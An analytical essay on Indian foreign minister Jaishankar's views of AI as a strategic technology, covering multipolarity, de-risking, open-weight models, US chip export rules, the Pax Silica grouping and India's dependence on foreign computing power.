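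That October, Jaishankar called AI the "mother of all technologies". He said it was hard to compare with other technologies, even nuclear technology, because it has so many applications and will affect so many people. He also called for regulation, guardrails and greater inclusiveness, according to Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026).

The nuclear comparison fails in a second way, which matters more for regulation. Nuclear controls work, as far as they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it.

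His insistence on inclusiveness may also come from India's nuclear history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states and asked all other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. India stayed outside the treaty for decades, objecting to that division, and could see AI rules written by the countries that now lead in AI in much the same way. At the UN he had pointed to a declaration by the BRICS group of emerging economies that calls for "democratic access to AI resources", as quoted in Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026).

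### The December 2026 argument

Jaishankar connected AI to the balance of power most fully at the tenth Global Technology Summit on 3 December 2026. He began by contrasting the closely guarded technologies of the past with today's commercial ones. According to Open Magazine, he said that a single event used to reveal a breakthrough to everyone, but now "there's no Alamogordo moment, there's no Sputnik moment". The first atomic bomb test took place near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July 1945, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

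This premise is mostly right, though people have looked for such moments. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's January 2025 model "AI's Sputnik moment". But a private company built the model and let anyone download it, so the example supports Jaishankar's premise more than it weakens it.

He then argued that open-source work speeds the spread of technology, so actors with few resources can compensate with ingenuity. His example was the use of AI by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. The example is weak because the Houthis owe much of their success to Iranian missiles and drones and to their position beside a narrow strait. AI may have made them more dangerous, but they could disrupt shipping without it.

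He also seems to have meant the Houthis as a warning. Kumar (2026), in *India should leverage its diversity and talent in the global tech race*, a report in Hindi, says that Jaishankar mentioned them out of concern about technology falling into the wrong hands. This concern sits awkwardly with his wish for democratic access to AI, because an armed group could also run the open Chinese models that India can run on its own servers.

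A further premise was that new capabilities quickly lead to counter-capabilities, as recent wars have shown. The war in Ukraine is good evidence for this. Both armies learned to jam the radio links of small drones, then began steering drones through long optical fibres, which jamming does not affect.

From this he concluded that no country can shape the international order as tightly as before, and that the world is entering an "unstable equilibrium". Kumar reports that Jaishankar expects this condition to last a long time, unlike an unstable equilibrium in physics, which the slightest disturbance ends. Jaishankar explained that it is unstable "because technology is so dynamic" and an equilibrium because it "will be the default setting". He appears to mean a rough balance in which the leads keep changing but nobody wins outright.

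### Does AI spread power or concentrate it?

The argument depends on how fast AI spreads. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, which matters more for conflict.

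This is very fast by the standards of earlier strategic technologies. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years. Sputnik may be the better comparison. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. But countries other than the two superpowers took much longer, and France, the third to launch a satellite on its own rocket, did so only in 1965.

Open-weight models change that pattern, because a country can use one without being able to build it. But access to newer models still depends on companies choosing to release them, and the companies releasing the best ones are now Chinese. If they stopped, users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date. The gap between open-weight models and the frontier is also wider than Raschka's figure of three months, because the leading laboratories have stronger models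 that they have not released.

The evidence on computing power points strongly towards concentration. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned roughly 80 per cent of that combined performance, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and may miss much of China's, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the American lead is too large for these gaps to reverse it. Spending is likely to preserve that lead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

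Computing power matters even to a country that never trains a frontier model. Modest hardware can run a downloaded model for a few thousand officials, but serving a billion citizens takes data centres full of chips that another government may be able to withhold.

AI therefore seems to be spreading one kind of power and concentrating another. Many more actors can now use capable models, including to do harm, but few can build the best ones or offer them to the whole world. The Houthis' power was limited in a similar way, since they could drive ships away from the Red Sea but could not set the terms of world trade. Jaishankar's conclusion that no country can tightly control the international order still holds. His broader claim that power has spread out fits AI much less well, because most of the hardware is in the United States and most of the rest is in China.

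### Does leading in some domains make a country a pole?

Some scholars deny that the world is multipolar. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that it is still unipolar, though less completely than in the 1990s, because the United States remains well ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. By their figures, American firms earned 53 per cent of global high-technology profits and Chinese firms 6 per cent. Jo Inge Bekkevold, in *No, the World Is Not Multipolar* (2023), counts two poles, since only the United States and China combine great economic size, military strength and worldwide influence.

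Jaishankar's remarks at Raisina contain an answer to both. He said that power is "not just a distribution of GDP and capabilities" and that different parts of the world will be strong in different domains. Saudi Arabia matters a great deal in oil, and Taiwan in chips, though neither is considered a pole. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. Brooks and Wohlforth could accept that no country leads in everything, and Jaishankar could agree that the United States has the most power overall.

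The underlying disagreement is about whether strength in one domain can be turned into strength in others. If it cannot, counting domains separately makes sense, and a country like India can bargain well from the few where it is strong. But a technology that is "all-pervasive and not just sectoral" is the most likely to bring strength in other domains. A lasting lead in AI could become a lead in weapons, medicine, finance and science, and strength in one domain would begin to go with strength in the others. Jaishankar's case for multipolarity therefore depends on AI leads being short, and a three-month lead is short only if the leader can do little in that time.

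## De-risking, trusted partners and India's place between the powers

If the leaders in AI keep their lead, India will depend for years on technology that other governments can withhold. Jaishankar's advice for that situation is to build capacity at home, deal with more countries, and work closely with the ones India trusts.

He gave the fullest version on 22 August 2026, at the Economic Times World Leaders Forum in New Delhi. He summed up the world's problems as three Cs (competition, conflict and choke points). He answered them with four Ds, according to webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar gives "realistic picture" of current world situation using 3-Cs* (2026): derisking, which he called his "biggest mantra"; diversifying; dealing with distortions in markets such as energy and fertiliser; and "Distrust and Diversify", his twist on "trust but verify".

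He also told companies to stop assuming that the lowest cost would decide everything, and to build in a "margin of safety". India's World, a foreign-policy magazine, reported this as a move from "just in time" supply chains, in which parts arrive as the factory needs them, to "just in case" ones. Jaishankar stressed that de-risking did not mean disengagement, and that India would keep doing business with everyone, including China, while building up its own industry.

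Jaishankar focused on domestic industry at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit on 14 November. He said programmes such as Atmanirbhar Bharat were more than economic policy, calling them "the building blocks of a foreign policy", according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026). Four days later in Tokyo, he praised Japan as a trusted partner and said most countries were now de-risking and diversifying, according to Hindustan Times' *Trusted India-Japan partnership vital amid global uncertainty, says Jaishankar* (2026).

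### Short of decoupling and of self-sufficiency

The word "de-risking" spread after Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, used it in March 2023 to describe a China policy that stopped short of decoupling. Decoupling means ending trade with a country, at least in important goods. A country can decouple without becoming self-sufficient by moving all its orders for those goods to a friendly country instead of making them at home, but it then depends on its new supplier.

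Indian officials reject self-sufficiency as a goal, even for chips. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri said in September 2026 that self-reliance in semiconductors did not require India to make everything itself, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's Semiconductor Self-Reliance Means Trusted Partnerships, Not Isolation*.

A buyer might gain from de-risking but not from decoupling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Indian carmaker spends 100 million rupees a year on Chinese magnets and a Japanese supplier charges 40 per cent more. Buying a quarter of the magnets from Japan would add 10 million rupees a year. A Chinese cut-off would cost the company 300 million in lost production, but the Japanese magnets would save 100 million of that because they would go into the most profitable cars. The switch is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 10 per cent.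 Moving the other three-quarters would add 30 million a year and save the remaining 200 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 15 per cent. At 12 per cent, the company should buy a quarter of its magnets from Japan and the rest from China.

This calculation overstates the benefit of diversification if the Japanese supplier makes its magnets from metal refined in China, since Beijing could then stop both supplies at once. It also leaves out competitors. A rival that buys only from China will be cheaper in every year without a disruption, so a single company will find it hard to follow Jaishankar's advice about cost. That is probably the best argument for public money, such as India's magnet subsidy.

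When an interviewer asked in October whether India could trust a trade deal with the United States, Jaishankar compared foreign policy to "portfolio management in a very volatile market", IANS reported. The comparison suggests how "Distrust and Diversify" can fit with his praise of trusted partners, though the two seem to clash. An investor can think well of a company without putting all her savings into it. On this view, India should get more of what it needs from partners it trusts more, but should not depend on any one of them for everything.

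### What India brings and what it lacks

Jaishankar has described India as a "power in the middle", with 1.4 billion people and a $4 trillion economy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘India a power in middle with 1.4bn people, $4 tn economy’* (2026). Analysts prefer the labels "techno-nationalism" and "swing technology partner", neither of which is Jaishankar's. The economist Robert Reich was writing about "techno-nationalism" in 1987, when Americans were worried about Japan. "Swing technology partner" comes from "global swing states", which Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine applied to India, Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey in 2012.

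"Techno-nationalism" describes Jaishankar fairly well when he treats chip factories as foreign policy, but less well when he says India should share the work with others. The "swing" label has a bigger problem, because a swing voter must be willing to vote for either side. India is very unlikely to join a Chinese technology bloc, given the two countries' disputed border and the soldiers facing each other across it. India could still decline to side with the United States, which gives it some leverage over Washington, but less than the label implies.

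India's main assets are its people and its market. By a common estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers are Indian. India has also built shared systems that any bank or company can build on, which it calls digital public infrastructure. They include the Aadhaar identity number and the UPI payment network, which now handles more than 20 billion payments a month. The Trump administration wants to sell American AI abroad, and *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026), a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, describes India's engineers, data and market as making it "indispensable" to Washington. That may be an overstatement, since the United States built its lead in AI without selling much of it to India, though many of the engineers were Indian.

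Bhandari (2026) points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that Indian companies are among the top ten suppliers of the backup power units and switchgear that large data centres use.

India's gaps are in the most advanced technology. It has no frontier AI model. Its largest chip factory under construction, Tata's plant at Dholera in Gujarat, is designed for chips of 28 nanometres and above, while the best AI chips need processes several generations newer. The government's shared pool for researchers and start-ups had about 38,000 AI processors at the start of 2026, and in February the government announced 20,000 more. A single American system, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 in March 2025. Bhandari calls raw computing power India's main bottleneck and notes that the computing power it does have comes from Nvidia and Google.

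### The right to an AI ecosystem of one's own

At the UN in September 2026, Jaishankar defended a national right over AI that extends to a country's "own models, and deployment strategies". He also promised that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, and complained that "market denial" was undermining poorer countries' right to industrialise, according to webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026).

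A right to develop AI models is of limited use to a country that cannot get the chips to train them. But foreign suppliers have much more control over some layers of the AI ecosystem than others.

| Layer | Where India gets it | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | Existing chips keep running, but India cannot add or replace any |
| Cloud services and closed models | Mostly American companies | Service can stop within hours |
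| Open-weight models | Mostly Chinese and American developers | Downloaded copies keep working, but improvements stop |
| Indian models | Indian companies, training on imported chips | Existing models survive, but larger successors may not appear |
| Identity and payment systems | Built in India | Little direct effect |

The quickest danger is therefore in the second row, though chips get most of the attention. India has already experienced it briefly. In July 2025 the European Union, but not India or the United States, sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 per cent. Microsoft then cut off the company's email and other services, and restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi.

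Given such dependence, a modest Indian model on an Indian server may be worth having even if a foreign one is much better, because a ministry could fall back on it. Building such a fallback is a more achievable aim than technological independence, and it is probably the most useful reading of what Jaishankar told the UN.

### The diffusion rule as a test

The Biden administration's short-lived AI diffusion rule shows how well the three-part advice would work against chip restrictions. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Nearly every other country, including India, faced a national limit equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's leading chips of the time, through 2027.

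A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could double the limit, companies that passed American checks could obtain much larger allowances of their own, and orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards it. Even without private purchases, the 58,000 processors that India's government has bought or promised for its public pool would have exceeded the basic limit, though the comparison is rough because the pool includes weaker chips.

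Making chips at home would not have helped, since a factory for advanced chips takes many years to build and India has not started one. Diversification would have helped very little. A buyer can choose between Nvidia, AMD and Google, but all three are American companies that rely on the same Taiwanese factories. Huawei was the main alternative, but China's chipmakers cannot meet demand at home, and an Indian ministry would feel little safer relying on Huawei. Nor did having a trusted partner protect India, because that partner, the United States, had written the rule. Japan and Australia, which belong with India and the United States to the grouping known as the Quad, were among the eighteen countries the rule favoured, but India was not.

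The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to comply. India gained from a change of government in Washington and from heavy lobbying by Nvidia, which wanted to keep its customers. Nvidia's lobbying suggests that being a large buyer offers some protection, because it gives the seller a reason to argue the buyer's case. Jaishankar came closer to describing this in October 2026, when he said that the question in an interdependent world was "who leverages what?" and counted a country's market size and purchasing power among the sources of influence, according to Open Magazine's *Jaishankar’s ‘Goldilocks’ Pitch*. This protection is weaker than having a second supplier, but for advanced chips it may be the best that India can do for some years.

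### Pax Silica

India had earlier faced a cap, but in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a grouping the US State Department had launched on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. India was absent from the launch. Sergio Gor, the American ambassador in New Delhi, said in January that it would be invited, and India signed on 20 February, the last day of the AI summit it was hosting. The Wire reported that it also signed a bilateral addendum.

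The terms of the declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, are loose, and mostly list what the signatories recognise, believe and encourage. The signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This is nearly the opposite of the diffusion rule, but it does not guarantee supply. In return, they intend to coordinate enforcement of their own rules protecting sensitive technology, and they "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks". The text refers to "countries or entities of concern" without naming China.

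Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, said at the signing that "we say no to weaponised dependency", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Jaishankar had taken a similar position earlier that month when he represented India at a meeting on critical minerals in Washington, where he argued for de-risking supply chains through international cooperation.

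Membership fits easily with strategic autonomy under the February text, which contains no duty to defend anyone, no vote that binds India and no list of forbidden suppliers. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States as well, and thinks that if it shuts Chinese firms out of its AI supply chains, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. India could also point out that it belongs to BRICS alongside China and Russia, and has left neither group to please the other.

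The San Francisco Declaration, which India and nine other countries signed on 15 November 2026, makes the question harder. This time they committed themselves to a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to working together to protect them. The technologies include those that could give hostile actors military advantages or "undue economic leverage", according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). Once ten governments share a list, each will find it easier to ask why another still buys from or sells to a company when doing so conflicts with the list.

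That matters because India still needs Chinese parts, machines and often technicians to build the industries meant to reduce its dependence on China. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) said membership presented India with "a new dilemma". Beijing could penalise India for joining without objecting in public, by taking longer to approve the next batch of magnet licences.

Pax Silica is compatible with strategic autonomy as long as India decides for itself what to refuse. The test will come when Washington wants India to stop buying a cheap Chinese product that India considers harmless, perhaps network equipment or an open-weight model run on an Indian server.

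The benefits are also uncertain. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, thinks the grouping is the best available way to pursue American aims, but he found few tangible results by August 2026. He also reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The lack of binding commitments protects India's autonomy, but it also means India cannot hold anyone to a promise to supply chips.

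The Quad has moved in the same direction. It set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies in 2021 and launched an initiative on critical minerals in July 2025, and all four members signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Hindustan Times editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) concluded that India's best option was to partner with trusted leaders in frontier technology and become a dependable supplier where it is strong. In his speeches, Jaishankar says more about whether India can trust others than about why they should rely on India, so the editorial's point about being a dependable supplier is a useful addition.

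### The "China mistake"

At the Raisina Dialogue in March 2026, two weeks after India joined Pax Silica, US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that the United States would not repeat with India the mistake it had made with China twenty years earlier. He said the United States had let China develop its markets and then found China beating it commercially. Jaishankar replied at the same conference that India's own strength, not the mistakes of others, would determine its rise.

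This was a good retort, but only partly true. China's rise owed a great deal both to Chinese policy and workers and to the American market, which opened wider after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. India will probably need foreign customers and technology just as much. Landau's remark suggests that the United States wants India to be strong enough to worry China, but not strong enough to compete with American companies. If so, American help has a limit, and India might reach it first in AI and chips. Landau's remark supports Jaishankar's case for diversifying better than Jaishankar's own reply does.

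### Does multipolarity cost India American support?

Ashley Tellis, who worked on the civil nuclear agreement from the American side, thinks Jaishankar's whole approach is mistaken. In *India's Great-Power Delusions* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), he argues that even if India grows well, it will still be much weaker than China at mid-century, and so cannot balance China without the United States. Yet India, he says, promotes a multipolar world, which would reduce American power, and avoids the close alignment that would give Washington a reason to help.

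The United States imposed a 50 per cent tariff on India within about two months of the article, and closer ties might only have given Washington more to threaten. Treaty allies faced tariffs too. But Japan and South Korea, which had been in the favoured group under the diffusion rule, settled at 15 per cent, so alignment did seem to help them. The comparison is imperfect because both also promised very large investments in the United States, and neither was under as much pressure over Russian oil.

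Tellis's argument is strongest on war. American intelligence might help India in a fight on the Himalayan border in a way that a second supplier of magnets would not. Jaishankar can answer that India already gets a good deal of this help without an alliance, as it did during the 2020 border crisis, because the United States has its own reasons for wanting China checked. That answer holds only while those reasons last, and a US–China bargain could remove them.

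### Limits at home

A different criticism is that India's main constraints are domestic, which limits what skilful diplomacy can achieve. India spends about 0.6 per cent of its national income on research and development, compared with more than 2.5 per cent in China. Manufacturing accounts for roughly 13 per cent of the economy, below the 25 per cent target the government set in 2014. Many of the best Indian AI researchers work in California.

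Jaishankar would accept much of this, and he more or less concedes it in his "building blocks" remark. He could also point to Apple, whose suppliers now assemble about a fifth of the world's iPhones in India, up from hardly any a decade ago. But assembly uses imported components, many of them Chinese, and moving from there to designing and making advanced chips is a much larger step. The criticism seems right that India's home capacity will be the slowest of his three parts to arrive, and India will have to rely on the other two until it does.

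### When the trusted partner imposes the tariff

The partners Jaishankar recommends also use economic pressure, and this is the objection closest to his own argument. The United States cut its tariff on Indian goods from 50 to 18 per cent under an interim trade framework in February 2026. On the day India signed the Pax Silica declaration, the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for that tariff, and President Trump responded with a 10 per cent levy on all countries. A company deciding where to build a factory could have seen four different tariff rates in seven months.

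Jaishankar has two replies. One is to keep disputes in one area from affecting cooperation in others. In November 2026 he said that the American midterm elections would not change India's relationship with the United States and that the two countries agreed on defence and security, according to Hindustan Times' *Midterm election results wouldn’t change India’s relationship with US* (2026). This separation held only partly in 2025. Military exercises continued during the tariff dispute, but the Quad leaders' summit that India was due to host that year did not take place.

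His other reply is a portfolio of partners, in which India trusts each for some things and depends on none for everything. This works for trade, where Europe, Japan and the Gulf can take some of the goods that Americans do not buy, but it works badly for advanced AI chips, because nearly every available supplier is subject to American export law. In October, eight months after the interim framework, he was still saying of the full trade deal that "it's never done till it's done", IANS reported.
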